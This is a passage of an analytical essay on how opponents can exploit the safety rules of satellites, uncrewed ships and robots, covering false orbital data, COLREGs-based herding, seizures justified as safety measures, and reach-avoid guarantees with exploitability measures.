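When the collision probability is right at the threshold of 1 in 10,000, the satellite would have been fine without moving 9,999 times out of 10,000. The threshold is still sensible, because a collision can destroy both satellites and leave debris in orbit for years. But an opponent only has to create the appearance of a very small risk to make the satellite move. The operator also can't identify a malicious alert from the fact that the objects would have missed, since that is true of nearly all alerts.

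The size of the burn a satellite needs to move depends mostly on how much warning its operator has. By the drift formula above, a satellite can shift its position by 2 kilometres with a burn of about 0.8 centimetres per second if it acts a day ahead. If it has only one orbit left, it needs about 12 centimetres per second, or 15 times as much. Returning to its original orbit roughly doubles the total velocity change in both cases.

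### Close approaches and false orbital data

An opponent could force these moves by repeatedly sending its own satellite close to another one, but this also uses up the opponent's propellant, and other countries can see it. Supplying false data takes fewer resources. Operators can measure their own satellites' positions, but they usually depend on others for data on debris. *EphemeriShield* (2021), a proposal for protecting this data, describes how an attacker could alter the recorded orbits of debris to cause false alarms and make satellites waste propellant. In a more ambitious version, which would be a form of herding, the attacker tricks several operators into moves that make a collision with someone else's satellite more likely.

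Graczyk, Esteves-Verissimo and Völp (2021) point out in *Sanctuary lost* that small countries and terrorist groups could carry out cyberattacks on spacecraft and may not care whether space remains usable. They add that satellites have very little spare propellant, which operators typically keep for emergencies.

Draining a satellite's propellant could also make a physical attack easier. Five last-minute moves of the kind described above, including the return burns, would use about 1.2 metres per second, roughly a quarter of the 5 metres per second in the main pursuit experiments by Eddy and colleagues. Losing that much would put the target at about the same disadvantage as when the best pursuer caught it 84% of the time. A real satellite may carry much more propellant, in which case the attacker would need to cause many more false alarms.

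Satellites have had to move because of other satellites, but none of the cases below establishes that anyone has forced a satellite to move in order to waste its propellant. Dickey and Wilson (2023), in *Why There Should Not Be a Norm for "Minimum Safe Distance" Between Satellites*, report that China complained about close passes by SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which it said had forced its crewed space station to manoeuvre. They also describe a Russian satellite that manoeuvred near a US government satellite in a way that a US general considered threatening. Eddy and colleagues cite more than six unexplained close approaches by Chinese and Russian satellites between January 2024 and March 2025.

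Large constellations may be more exposed because they automate much of their collision avoidance. Starlink has thousands of satellites, far too many for people to review every alert. If the software acts on data without a separate check, an attacker can cause a burn by supplying false data. A single false report of debris could also cause many satellites to move if the reported orbit crosses theirs.

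*EphemeriShield* proposes checking new orbital data before accepting it. This should expose crude changes, because debris has no engine and can't suddenly switch orbits. Small changes are harder to detect because public orbital data is often wrong by a kilometre or more, and a much smaller change can cause an alert. The false drone positions described earlier were hard to detect for the same reason.

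Operators could instead ask a second tracking service to confirm the object's position before they move. The check takes time, and a later burn uses more propellant. If waiting for confirmation means moving one orbit before the predicted close approach instead of a day before, it saves propellant only when fewer than about one in 15 alerts turns out to require a move. Checking early avoids most of this trade-off if the second service can observe the object in time.

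### Wearing down a defender's warnings

An opponent can also use false alarms to make a defender stop responding. *Detecting Satellite Maneuver Intent Using Game Theory* (He, Brown and colleagues, 2025) models a defending satellite, Blue, and a possible attacker, Red. At some point Red receives an order to attack, but Blue never learns when. Blue can only watch how Red moves and decide when to go on alert.

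Blue can't stay on alert all the time, because an alert represents measures that drain its resources, such as evasive manoeuvres. In one version of the model, the chance that an attack succeeds equals the share of a recent period that Blue spent off alert. Suppose this period is two hours and Blue can spend ten hours on alert in total. Five two-hour false alarms would use up all ten hours, and an attack more than two hours after the last alarm ended would be certain to succeed if Red could reach Blue.

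In this Stackelberg game, Blue commits to its alert rule first. He and colleagues consider three kinds of rule, in which Blue goes on alert when Red comes within a set distance, is on a collision course, or could soon get onto one with a single manoeuvre. They describe the distance rule as simple and fast but "easily tricked", because Red only has to come within that distance and leave again. The third rule is better but takes much more computation.

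Red could stay next to Blue until the alert budget ran out. He and colleagues suggest that countries avoid this because it would raise political tensions, so their model penalises Red for staying close. Brief visits would be penalised less, so they may be a better way to cause false alarms.

False alarms can also change how people interpret the next warning. If an adversary makes 19 harmless approaches for every hostile one, 95% of the resulting warnings will be false even if the detection system never misses a manoeuvre, so an operator who ignored them all would usually be right.

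He and colleagues haven't solved the game or tested this kind of deception. What they did test is a score for how much a manoeuvre improves Red's opportunity to attack:

score = T_before / (T_before + T_after)

Here T_before and T_after are the shortest times in which Red could reach Blue, calculated from the orbital data before and after the manoeuvre. A score of 0.5 means the time has not changed, and a score near 1 means Red can now reach Blue much faster.

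The paper applied the score to HTV-1, a Japanese cargo craft that visited the International Space Station in 2009. The score reached 0.96 on the final approach, when the shortest time fell from 22 minutes to one. HTV-1 was delivering supplies, so the score measures the ability to attack, not the intention. The score also separated manoeuvres from ordinary drift less clearly than the paper suggests. It was 0.63 after the craft's first height adjustment and 0.67 a day later, with no published manoeuvre in between. A threshold low enough to flag the height adjustment would also have flagged the later reading.

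Red could keep the score low by approaching gradually. If each update cut the shortest time Red needs to strike by 10%, the score would be 0.53 every time, but after 22 updates Red could strike in a tenth of the original time. Comparing the latest data with a much older record, as well as with the previous one, would fix this, since the score over the whole period would be 0.91. The extra comparison wouldn't stop the false alarms, because a feint and the start of a real attack can look exactly the same.

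### Should every satellite have a keep-out zone?

Some strategists and diplomats want countries to agree on keep-out zones around satellites. Others could enter these zones only with consent. According to Dickey and Wilson, one proposal would set a radius of 700 kilometres for military communications and missile-warning satellites in geostationary orbit. Satellites in this orbit stay above the same point on the equator, about 36,000 kilometres up.

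Dickey and Wilson, analysts at the Aerospace Corporation, argue that such zones would take up too much of the orbit. They calculate that a zone 700 kilometres wide would eliminate ten of the slots in which geostationary satellites operate, each about 75 kilometres wide. But a zone with a radius of 700 kilometres would be 1,400 kilometres wide and cover about 19. The zones would also reach past the graveyard orbit, 300 to 500 kilometres above the geostationary orbit, where operators leave old satellites. If the graveyard were moved farther out, satellites would need more propellant to reach it, which might tempt some operators not to use it.

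They also argue that distance is a poor measure of danger. Two satellites in the same orbit can be close together without drifting into each other, while two on crossing orbits can be on opposite sides of the Earth and about to collide. When a dead Russian satellite hit an Iridium communications satellite in 2009, they were closing at over 22,000 miles per hour (35,000 km/h). At that speed, even a 700-kilometre zone would have given just over a minute's warning, and the dead satellite couldn't have obeyed the rule. An attacker can also jam a satellite's signals or hack its ground station without going near it.

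These objections are strongest for low orbits, where satellites cross at high speed. The 700-kilometre proposal concerns geostationary orbit, where approaches are usually much slower. By the drift formula, a satellite that changes its speed by 1 metre per second would take about two and a half days to cover 700 kilometres along the orbit. Such a zone could give useful warning of a slow approach, though a satellite that used more propellant would arrive sooner.

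Dickey and Wilson would rather have operators share data, agree on how to assess collision risk and keep lines of communication open. They point out that the collision rules at sea don't set a minimum distance either. Their approach makes sense for preventing accidents, but collision probability is a poor measure of the threat from a satellite waiting for orders 50 kilometres away, because it may have almost no chance of colliding until it manoeuvres. They suggest dealing with threats by identifying irresponsible behaviour, which requires agreement on what counts as irresponsible.

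A further problem, which they don't discuss, is that a keep-out zone moves with its satellite. If a country sends a satellite to within 100 kilometres of someone else's, each is inside the other's zone, and the rule has to specify which must leave. Unless the rule favours whichever was there first, a country could use its own zone to push a rival out of position, much as the parked guard blocks the bandit.

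Smaller zones work well when the visiting spacecraft cooperates. For example, the 200-metre sphere around the International Space Station is part of an approach procedure that visiting craft follow. Such a zone is much easier to enforce than one that applies to an opponent.

### Safety checks on board

A spacecraft also needs safety checks that work without waiting for its operators. According to Graczyk and colleagues, most ground stations lose contact with a satellite once it passes out of view, and an opponent can work out the satellite's orbit. An opponent could therefore time its approach for when the operators can't respond.

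*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, known as STARS, that trained neural networks to control satellites on a hypothetical inspection mission. A safety filter checks the networks' commands against 14 constraints at once, covering motion, power, temperature and distance from other objects.

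Some constraints, such as limits on propellant use, don't fit the mathematical form described in the first section, so a separate switching mechanism enforces them. A propellant limit is useful against an opponent who tries to make a satellite use up its propellant, but it can conflict with the minimum distance. If the opponent keeps approaching, the satellite eventually has to break one of the two limits, so its designers need to decide in advance which one. Human supervisors can change the limits during a mission or override the system with their own commands, but only while they are in contact with the satellite.

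The team also found that when the safety filter corrected a neural network's mistakes during training without penalty, the network came to depend on the filter in risky situations instead of learning to behave safely. Penalising the network each time the filter intervened helped prevent this. The penalty should also make the satellite harder to exploit, because a satellite that regularly operates at the edge of its safety constraints gives an opponent more chances to trigger them.

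Hobbs and colleagues report a separate project in which one craft learned during the encounter how a second craft avoided it, then used that knowledge to herd the second towards a chosen place. This method did significantly better than a baseline. The same programme was developing both safety constraints for satellites and a way to exploit avoidance behaviour. Testing the two against each other would show how much control an opponent can gain over a satellite that obeys all 14 constraints.

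## Uncrewed ships bound by the collision rules at sea

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, set detailed rules for which of two ships has to move out of the other's way, whereas satellites have no binding rule for this. The COLREGs apply to ships with and without crews. Sailors rely on them to predict what other ships will do, and an opponent can likewise predict which way an uncrewed ship will turn.

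### Which vessel gives way

When two vessels risk colliding, the rules usually require one, the give-way vessel, to keep clear and the other, the stand-on vessel, to keep its course and speed. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) summarises how this works for vessels under engine power. An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the other. If two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). If their paths cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way, preferably by passing behind.

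The give-way vessel must act early and change course or speed enough for the other vessel to notice. Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel at first holds its course and speed. It may act once it becomes clear that the other vessel isn't giving way, and it must act once the two are so close that the other vessel can't prevent a collision alone. In a crossing, it should avoid turning to port (left), because the other vessel may turn to starboard at the last moment and hit it.

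Rule 2 imposes a general duty of good seamanship. Under the text published by NOAA, the US ocean agency, a crew that follows the other rules is still responsible if it neglects a precaution required by ordinary seamanship or special circumstances. Rule 2 also lets a vessel depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

The COLREGs contain few numbers and set no minimum distance between ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that many provisions are ambiguous, which makes it hard to verify that software applies them correctly. It also cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which breaches of the rules were the largest contributing factor. An uncrewed ship will therefore meet vessels that break the rules even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

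### A boat that keeps crossing from starboard

There seems to be no documented case of anyone using the give-way rule to trap an uncrewed ship, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose such a ship is heading north at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots). A motorboat off its starboard bow is heading west at the same speed, and both are 1,000 metres from the point where their paths cross. They will collide in 200 seconds unless one of them changes course or speed.

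The boat is on the ship's starboard side, so the ship has to give way. If the ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard, it passes behind the boat and never comes closer than 366 metres. It can then turn back towards its original line, and the detour adds about 42 seconds.

The boat's driver can speed ahead, circle back to the starboard side and do it again. In open water this is little more than a nuisance, since even an unbroken series of such detours would make the journey only 15% longer.

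An opponent can cause a longer delay with the same effort if the ship's operator requires a wider clearance. If the ship has to stay 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) from other vessels, it has to make the same 30-degree turn about 10 kilometres from the crossing point, and each detour adds about seven minutes. In a channel with no room to turn, the ship has to slow down or stop instead.

The boat can also slow to 1.8 metres per second as the ship turns. This puts the two back on a collision course, and the ship has to turn farther to starboard. The opponent can herd the ship this way, knowing in advance which direction it will turn. If there were a shoal or a maritime border to starboard, the consequences would be much more serious than a delay.

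### Where the ship can refuse

The boat breaks the rules when it slows down, because a stand-on vessel has to keep its course and speed. A court might also find that someone who repeatedly sets up collisions on purpose is neglecting good seamanship. But the ship still has to avoid the collision, so these violations only help its owner afterwards.

The ship has more freedom not to give way if the boat comes from behind, because the boat is then an overtaking vessel and has to keep clear until it is well past, even if it later turns across the ship's bow. To create a new duty for the ship to give way, the driver has to get far enough ahead to start a separate encounter, which is easy in a fast motorboat but difficult in a slow one.

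If the boat comes from port, the boat has to give way. The ship can hold its course for a while, but Rule 17 eventually requires it to act. That requirement is like announcing, in the game of chicken described earlier, that you will swerve if the other driver doesn't. Waiting also makes the manoeuvre riskier. A 30-degree turn made 1,000 metres from the crossing point leaves 366 metres of clearance, but the same turn made at 300 metres leaves only 110 metres.

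The ship also has to estimate when the boat can no longer avoid the collision by itself, without knowing how tightly the boat can turn. A small motorboat can safely wait much longer than a tanker before turning away. An opponent who has watched the ship a few times may know the distance at which its software stops waiting for the other vessel to give way.

Rule 2 doesn't help much here. It lets the ship break another rule to escape immediate danger but not to save time, so a ship that has given way to the same boat ten times still has to give way the eleventh time.

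An uncrewed ship also can't easily claim special status. Vessels that can't manoeuvre properly have priority over ordinary ones, but a February 2024 article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that the normal delay in controlling a vessel remotely doesn't qualify. A breakdown might qualify. The new international code for autonomous ships, discussed below, also specifies that they have no privilege over conventional ships.

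### Several boats at once

Suppose two boats are on a collision course with an uncrewed ship, one approaching from starboard and the other from port. The ship has to change its course or speed for the first boat but maintain its course and speed for the second. The COLREGs don't explicitly resolve this conflict because they are written for pairs of vessels. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) presents what it calls the first systematic method for extending them to any number of vessels.

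Eriksen and colleagues use a simpler solution, in which the duty to give way takes priority over the duty to stand on. In one of their simulations, a vessel met three others at once, one head-on, one from starboard and one from port. All four turned to starboard, and none of the three came within 575 metres of it.

An opponent could defeat this solution by running a boat alongside the ship's starboard side, so that the ship can't turn right without hitting it. If the ship turns left, it heads towards the boat coming from port, and if it holds its course, it hits the one coming from starboard. It can still stop, unless another boat is following close behind. In that case no action satisfies every duty, and the ship can only choose the least dangerous one, as Rule 2 allows. If it does stop, the boats can keep it stuck by staying around it, though their drivers would be breaking several rules.

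Something similar has happened by accident. *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts*, a report from the confidential safety-reporting scheme CHIRP, describes an uncrewed vessel leaving a fuelling jetty with a support boat. Many sailing vessels entering the harbour surrounded them both, and neither could manoeuvre safely. Because the support boat was trapped too, a crew aboard the uncrewed vessel might not have helped.

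CHIRP suggests that the vessel's operators may have assumed the yachts would give way or the traffic would sort itself out. Under the rules, that would be a poor assumption, because a vessel under engine power must normally keep clear of one under sail, whichever side it comes from. An opponent could therefore do better with a sailing dinghy than a motorboat, at least in a harbour, where it doesn't need to be fast. In narrow channels, however, sailing vessels and small boats must not get in the way of a ship that can't safely leave the channel.

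CHIRP advises crews to delay departure if they don't have a clear picture of the traffic. This is good advice on a busy harbour afternoon, because the yachts will eventually tie up. But an opponent with a few boats could stay outside the harbour until the uncrewed vessel's operators gave up on the trip.

### How planners handle vessels that ignore the rules

The system that Eriksen and colleagues simulated has three layers. The first plans an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. The second plans six minutes ahead, follows the COLREGs strictly and updates once a minute. The third updates every five seconds and avoids any vessel that gets too close, even one that should have given way. The last two layers match the structure of Rule 17, with one for standing on and the other for when standing on becomes dangerous.

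In one test, a boat that should have given way kept coming. The uncrewed vessel's second layer held course, and its third layer then avoided the boat by 185.5 metres. When crossing vessels followed the rules, the distance was always more than 500 metres. In another test, two boats on parallel courses suddenly turned across the uncrewed vessel's path, and it missed them by 326.4 and 106.6 metres.

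These results are encouraging but limited. The simulated system knew the exact position and speed of every vessel. It also avoided the first boat by turning to port. The paper describes this as following Rule 17, but its own summary of the rule is to avoid turning to port in that situation. Eriksen and colleagues left vessels that behave "dangerously or hostile" for future work.

An opponent might also exploit the difference in timing between the layers. If a boat turns just after the second layer has updated, that layer can keep using an outdated picture for up to a minute. A boat moving at 5 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time, and the third layer then has to prevent the collision with a smaller margin.

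More recent work has improved the planning but doesn't seem to have tested it against opponents. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports no collisions or rule violations in ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, but both vessels ran the same planner. In the one head-on encounter described in detail, each vessel planned half of the avoiding turn and predicted that the other would do the rest. The ORCA drones described earlier relied on the same kind of cooperation, and a false neighbour was enough to mislead them. The ship planner updates ten times a second, so it would probably adjust to a vessel that merely failed to turn, but a vessel that kept moving back into its path would be a harder test.

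*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) points out that an earlier safety filter, which keeps a ship out of a COLREGs-based zone around another vessel, doesn't consider the worst that neighbouring vessels might do.

### Grading the manoeuvres

A vessel can avoid every collision and still handle an encounter badly. One grading method, developed with US Navy funding, therefore uses 12 measures of rule-following, safety and mission progress. Each measure gets a score from 0 to 1, and the grade is a weighted average of the scores. Compared with most other measures, the closest distance to the other vessel counts three times as much, and crossing in front of it counts twice as much. A zero on either fails the run.

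Two simulated crossings illustrate how the method scores a vessel. In the first, the vessel correctly gave way but changed course and speed several times before passing behind the other vessel. It came within 1.89 nautical miles, slightly closer than the required 2, and scored 0.74. In the second, it made one obvious turn, kept its speed, came within 1.97 nautical miles and scored 0.99. The first score was lower mostly because of the repeated changes, which could confuse another crew.

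The method includes tests with vessels that break the rules, so it could also help measure exploitability. Testers could run an encounter with an ordinary boat, repeat it with a boat trying to be as disruptive as possible, and compare the grades. An opponent who forces many course changes should lower the grade even if no vessels come close to colliding.

But the method doesn't yet cover last-moment manoeuvres or the special circumstances that arise when several vessels meet, and an opponent could probably do the most damage in these situations. It also has no pass mark. Its developers propose comparing the software's grades with those of human ship handlers in Navy training simulators, which would show whether the software is as good as a competent sailor. Including hostile boats in that comparison would be useful, since human crews might do badly against them too.

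### Seizing craft in the name of safety

An opponent can also use safety as a legal argument for seizing an uncrewed craft. AFCEA's *Robotic Pawns* (2023), an essay by a retired US Navy officer, describes three such incidents. In December 2016, a Chinese salvage ship took one of two underwater gliders that a US Navy survey ship was operating in waters claimed by both China and the Philippines. In August 2022, a ship of Iran's Revolutionary Guard towed away a Saildrone, a small uncrewed surface craft, in the Arabian Gulf. The next month, an Iranian destroyer in the Red Sea hauled two more on board.

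Both countries said they had seized the craft for safety reasons. China said it had wanted to stop the glider from endangering passing ships and their crews. Iran said it was preventing accidents and suggested that the craft's navigation systems had failed. US officials replied that Iran had not acted like a professional maritime force and that the craft were sovereign US property. China and Iran eventually returned all the craft, but Navy specialists reported that sensitive camera equipment was missing after the Iranian seizures, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article.

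The argument does not depend on any of these craft having made a mistake. The essay points out that sailors have a customary duty to remove hazards to navigation, and that an adversary can plausibly claim that an uncrewed craft is malfunctioning. Nobody is on board to contradict the claim. Savitz (2024), in *Uncrewed maritime vessels*, adds that a craft's software and remote operators may not detect an imminent capture until it is too late.

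The safety argument would be stronger if the craft really had stopped. An opponent could surround it as described above, wait for it to stop, and then remove it, claiming it was a drifting hazard. If the craft signalled that it couldn't manoeuvre, it would have priority over most other vessels, but the signal would also support the opponent's claim.

The AFCEA essay suggests several ways to protect the craft, including escorts by crewed warships, a quick-response force, and explosives that destroy the craft if someone captures it. Escorts would help most with the legal problem, because their crews could report whether the craft was working normally. Explosives would make it much easier for an adversary to argue that the craft was dangerous.

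### Can a camera keep a lookout?

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and other suitable means. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that uncrewed craft with remote lookouts break this rule, and that adversaries exploit the breach to seize them. It concedes that the rule's text doesn't plainly require a person on board. It instead cites court decisions and seamanship manuals that treat a human lookout as essential, and claims that satellite links aren't reliable enough to satisfy "at all times".

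In *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025) suggest that a remote operator with suitable technology may satisfy the lookout rule. They note that sailors already accept radar as a way of seeing and loudspeakers as a way of hearing. But they expect courts to hold a remote operator to the same standard as a lookout on a crewed ship, and courts have ruled against crews that relied too heavily on technology.

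Even if uncrewed craft do break Rule 5, that doesn't necessarily entitle another country to take them. Lookout failures matter mainly when a court divides the blame for a collision, and nobody had collided with these craft. Fletcher and colleagues write that countries may not seize uncrewed vessels in violation of the law of the sea, and US policy is that state-owned ships on non-commercial service have sovereign immunity. The Chinese statement quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article also refers to danger to navigation and doesn't mention lookouts. Settling the lookout question would remove one argument for seizing a craft, but an adversary could still claim that it was broken.

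### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would come into force in January 2032.

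The full text of the code appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships and excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it wouldn't have applied to the craft that China and Iran seized. Ships under the code must follow the COLREGs. Remote operators may keep watch from shore, which supports Fletcher and colleagues' view of the lookout rule, though the code doesn't change that rule.

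When a ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, it should enter a fallback state chosen in advance. The code doesn't prescribe a specific fallback, such as stopping. The fallback should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Designers have to assess its risks and be able to test it. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at any time.

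The code also treats recovery as part of the fallback but sets no deadline for it. Under the code, a ship that loses communication after a security incident should stay in a suitable fallback state until it has a secure connection again, so someone who jams the link can decide how long the fallback lasts. If the fallback is to stop, the jammer also gets a stationary ship that looks broken. A fallback of sailing autonomously to a safe anchorage would be harder to exploit in this way, though a boat could still get in front of the ship.

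Under one provision, a manoeuvre to avoid a collision shouldn't create another situation with an intolerable risk, so a ship that opponents are trying to herd shouldn't avoid a motorboat by running onto a shoal. To comply, the software has to account for more than the current encounter, which the humanoid robots' filters failed to do.

The security chapter requires ways to detect intruders, physical attacks on the ship and cyber interference. A boat that keeps approaching from starboard doesn't clearly fit any of these, since each approach looks like ordinary traffic. The code does ask owners to identify additional security risks of autonomous operation, so a careful owner could include the risk of someone deliberately forcing the ship to give way. The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before it writes the mandatory one, which would be a good time to find out whether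 anyone is doing this to autonomous ships.

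## Proving that a system can finish its task against an informed opponent

A ship could comply with the new code for autonomous ships even if an opponent held it in place for a week. Safety filters don't guarantee progress either, because they depend on the planner for it, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. To close this gap, a designer has to prove that the system will stay safe and complete its task whatever an opponent who knows its safety rule does.

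Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, put this formally. Leaving out one extra condition, their requirement is:

there is a policy for the robot such that, for every policy of the opponent, the robot never enters a failure state and at some time reaches its goal

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The proof must fix the robot's policy before considering the opponent's. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors and an opponent can block only one at a time. If the opponent had to follow a fixed plan, the robot could win by taking the other door. But a real opponent watches the robot and adapts, so the robot needs one policy that works against every policy the opponent could use.

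### Two measures

Let P(r, a) be how well a system with safety rule r does its task when the opponent does a. The system's exploitability is

E(r) = P(r, a₀) − P(r, BR(r))

where a₀ is ordinary behaviour and BR(r) is the best response of an opponent who wants the task to fail. P should include a deadline, such as the share of deliveries that a robot completes within ten minutes, because the average delivery time is infinite if even one delivery never arrives. A robot that completes 95% on time among ordinary pedestrians and 20% against a best response has an exploitability of 75 percentage points.

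Search tools like those that found the roadside boxes and the false drone positions can give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a cleverer opponent might do more damage. A proof that holds against every opponent gives an upper bound.

Exploitability ignores what the attack costs the opponent. A second measure, the loss ratio, includes this:

loss ratio = victim's loss ÷ opponent's cost

Blockchain researchers call a similar measure the griefing factor. In *PREStO* (2019), a factor of 1 means that an attacker loses a dollar for every dollar that others lose. The paper also adds up the losses of everyone on the network. For a robotaxi, these would include the losses of drivers stuck behind it.

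A cone on the bonnet and a pair of boxes beside the road can both stop a car completely, but their loss ratios are very different. The four San Francisco cyclists spent 70 minutes, or 280 person-minutes in total, stopping three cars. If each car lost half an hour, the ratio is 90/280, or about 0.3. If one person takes a minute to put out two boxes that stop a car for half an hour, the ratio is 30.

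### Two doors and a blocker

Suppose a wall has two doors 10 metres apart. A blocker stands midway between them and can move at 1 metre per second. The robot must stay at least 2 metres from the blocker, so the blocker covers a door by coming within 2 metres of it. Each door is 5 metres away, so the blocker can cover either one in 3 seconds.

A robot that moves at 2 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time. If it starts less than 6 metres from either door and has a clear path to it, it gets through whatever the blocker does. A robot 3 metres directly in front of the blocker, however, is only 5.8 metres from each door, but the blocker can get in the way of a straight run to either.

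If the robot starts farther away, it might still win with a feint. When it goes up to one door, the blocker must stay within 2 metres of that door and then needs 6 seconds to cover the other. The robot can travel 12 metres in that time. The doors are 10 metres apart, so it has 2 metres to spare for a detour around the blocker. Whether that is enough depends on how the blocker moves.

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot can make a direct run from within 4.5 metres, but a feint can't work because the robot covers only 9 metres in 6 seconds. Stopping between the doors doesn't help either, because the blocker can guard both as long as the robot's distances to them add up to at least 9 metres, and they always add up to at least 10. If this robot starts more than 4.5 metres from both doors, a competent blocker can keep it out forever, even though the safety filter is working perfectly and the robot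 is in no danger.

Suppose the slower robot starts 6 metres from a door. It gets through in 4 seconds if the blocker stands still, but never gets through if the blocker plays a best response. With a one-minute deadline, its exploitability is 100 percentage points. From 4 metres away, it gets through in 2.7 seconds either way, so its exploitability is zero. But a delay of a third of a second would give the blocker time to cover the door.

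### Working backwards from the goal

The two-door problem is a reach-avoid game, in which one player tries to reach a target without entering a danger zone and the other tries to prevent it. The reach-avoid set is the set of states from which the first player can win whatever the opponent does. A state includes the positions of both players.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method that finds this set by starting at the end of the game. On a computer, it can work like this:

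1. Start with the safe states in which the robot is already at a door.
2. Add every safe state from which the robot has a move that leads into the set, however the blocker replies.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the first round adds states in which the faster robot is within 0.2 metres of a door that the blocker can't cover in time. The second round extends this distance to 0.4 metres. After 30 rounds, the set includes states from which the robot can win by running directly to a door almost 6 metres away while the blocker is midway. Any states from which a feint works appear in later rounds. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) solves a similar game, in which the defender can move only along a line. In that game, the set grows as the attacker gets more time, but the defender and an obstacle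 limit its growth.

The full method replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the procedure: score each possible trajectory, compute the score that results from the best control and the worst disturbance, and check whether it is positive. Let g(x) be positive when the robot is inside the goal, and let h(x) be the safety measure from the first section. In discrete time, the value V of a state satisfies

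V(x) = min{ h(x), max{ g(x), max over u of min over a of V(next state) } }

where u is the robot's action and a is the opponent's. The innermost part finds the robot's best move against the opponent's worst reply. The middle part lets the robot stop if it has already reached the goal, and the outer part makes V negative if the robot is in danger now. The robot can win wherever V is positive.

The opponent chooses its action *a* after seeing the robot's action *u*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls this an instantaneous informational advantage. The guarantee therefore covers an opponent that reacts instantly to the robot's current action, but not one that knows the robot's future actions.

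### Avoiding states where an opponent can pin the robot

The robot should therefore avoid entering any state from which an opponent can pin it, meaning keep it from its goal indefinitely. A filter based on the reach-avoid set rejects unsafe actions, as an ordinary filter does, but it also rejects safe actions that would let the opponent stop the robot from finishing.

Oh and colleagues built a filter of this kind. It first identifies the states within the goal where the robot can remain safe indefinitely, and then the states from which it can safely reach them. At each step, it picks the action closest to the planner's proposal that keeps the robot in one of these states. They compared it with two simpler filters in 1,000 simulated car races and 1,000 simulated attempts by a four-legged robot to jump a 25-centimetre gap:

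| What the filter preserves | Races without a collision | Overtakes per race | Successful jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to avoid failure | 98.2% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Ability to reach the goal safely | 56.8% | 3.6 | 63.3% |
| Ability to reach the goal and stay there safely | 98.0% | 9.6 | 86.9% |

The car with the first filter usually stayed behind a slower car. With the third filter, it overtook almost ten times as often and was about as safe. The other car wasn't trying to block it, so the races don't measure how exploitable the filters are. The jumps are a better test, because a learned adversary pushed the robot with forces of up to 30 newtons. A real robot with the third filter also made the jump.

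The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Oh and colleagues prove that the robot never loses the ability to finish, but not that it finishes. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a door and the blocker stands still midway between them. The robot can win at any moment, so the filter need not intervene even if the planner never moves the robot.

The backward calculation suggests a fix. Each state joins the set in a particular round, which gives the number of steps the robot needs to win from there. A filter that required this number to fall at every step would force the robot to arrive. It would also override the planner more often, so a designer might apply this rule only when a deadline is close.

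### The cost of computing the set

A computer usually stores the values on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The two-door game has four, because each player has two coordinates. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 100 million states. A second blocker raises the number to a trillion. If the players can't change speed instantly, their velocities become state variables too, and even the game with one blocker has 10 quadrillion states.

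Some systems split into parts that a computer can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results for a drone with ten state variables. Iskender avoids the grid for spacecraft, whose relative motion is nearly linear. The method calculates a distance the target can keep from the inspector whatever the inspector does, and a distance the inspector can get within whatever the target does. The outcome lies between the two. The first calculation correctly predicted whether the target would escape in all 200 trials. But the exact guarantees apply only when both craft commit to their plans in advance, so they don't cover an opponent who reacts.

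Neural networks can handle more variables by learning an approximation of V. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained networks backwards from the end of the task, one time window after another. In a test with 80 state variables and a known answer, the networks approved about 2% of the states they should have rejected. In another test, two cars had to pass each other on a road narrowed by a stranded vehicle, and they failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. The cars were coordinating, so this result doesn't show how either would do against a hostile driver.

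Feng and colleagues also checked the networks statistically. For typical starting positions in the two-car test, they showed with very high confidence that the failure rate was at most 1%. This bound is useful against random failures but less useful against an opponent. If 1% of states lead to failure, an opponent who can find them will try to steer the system into one.

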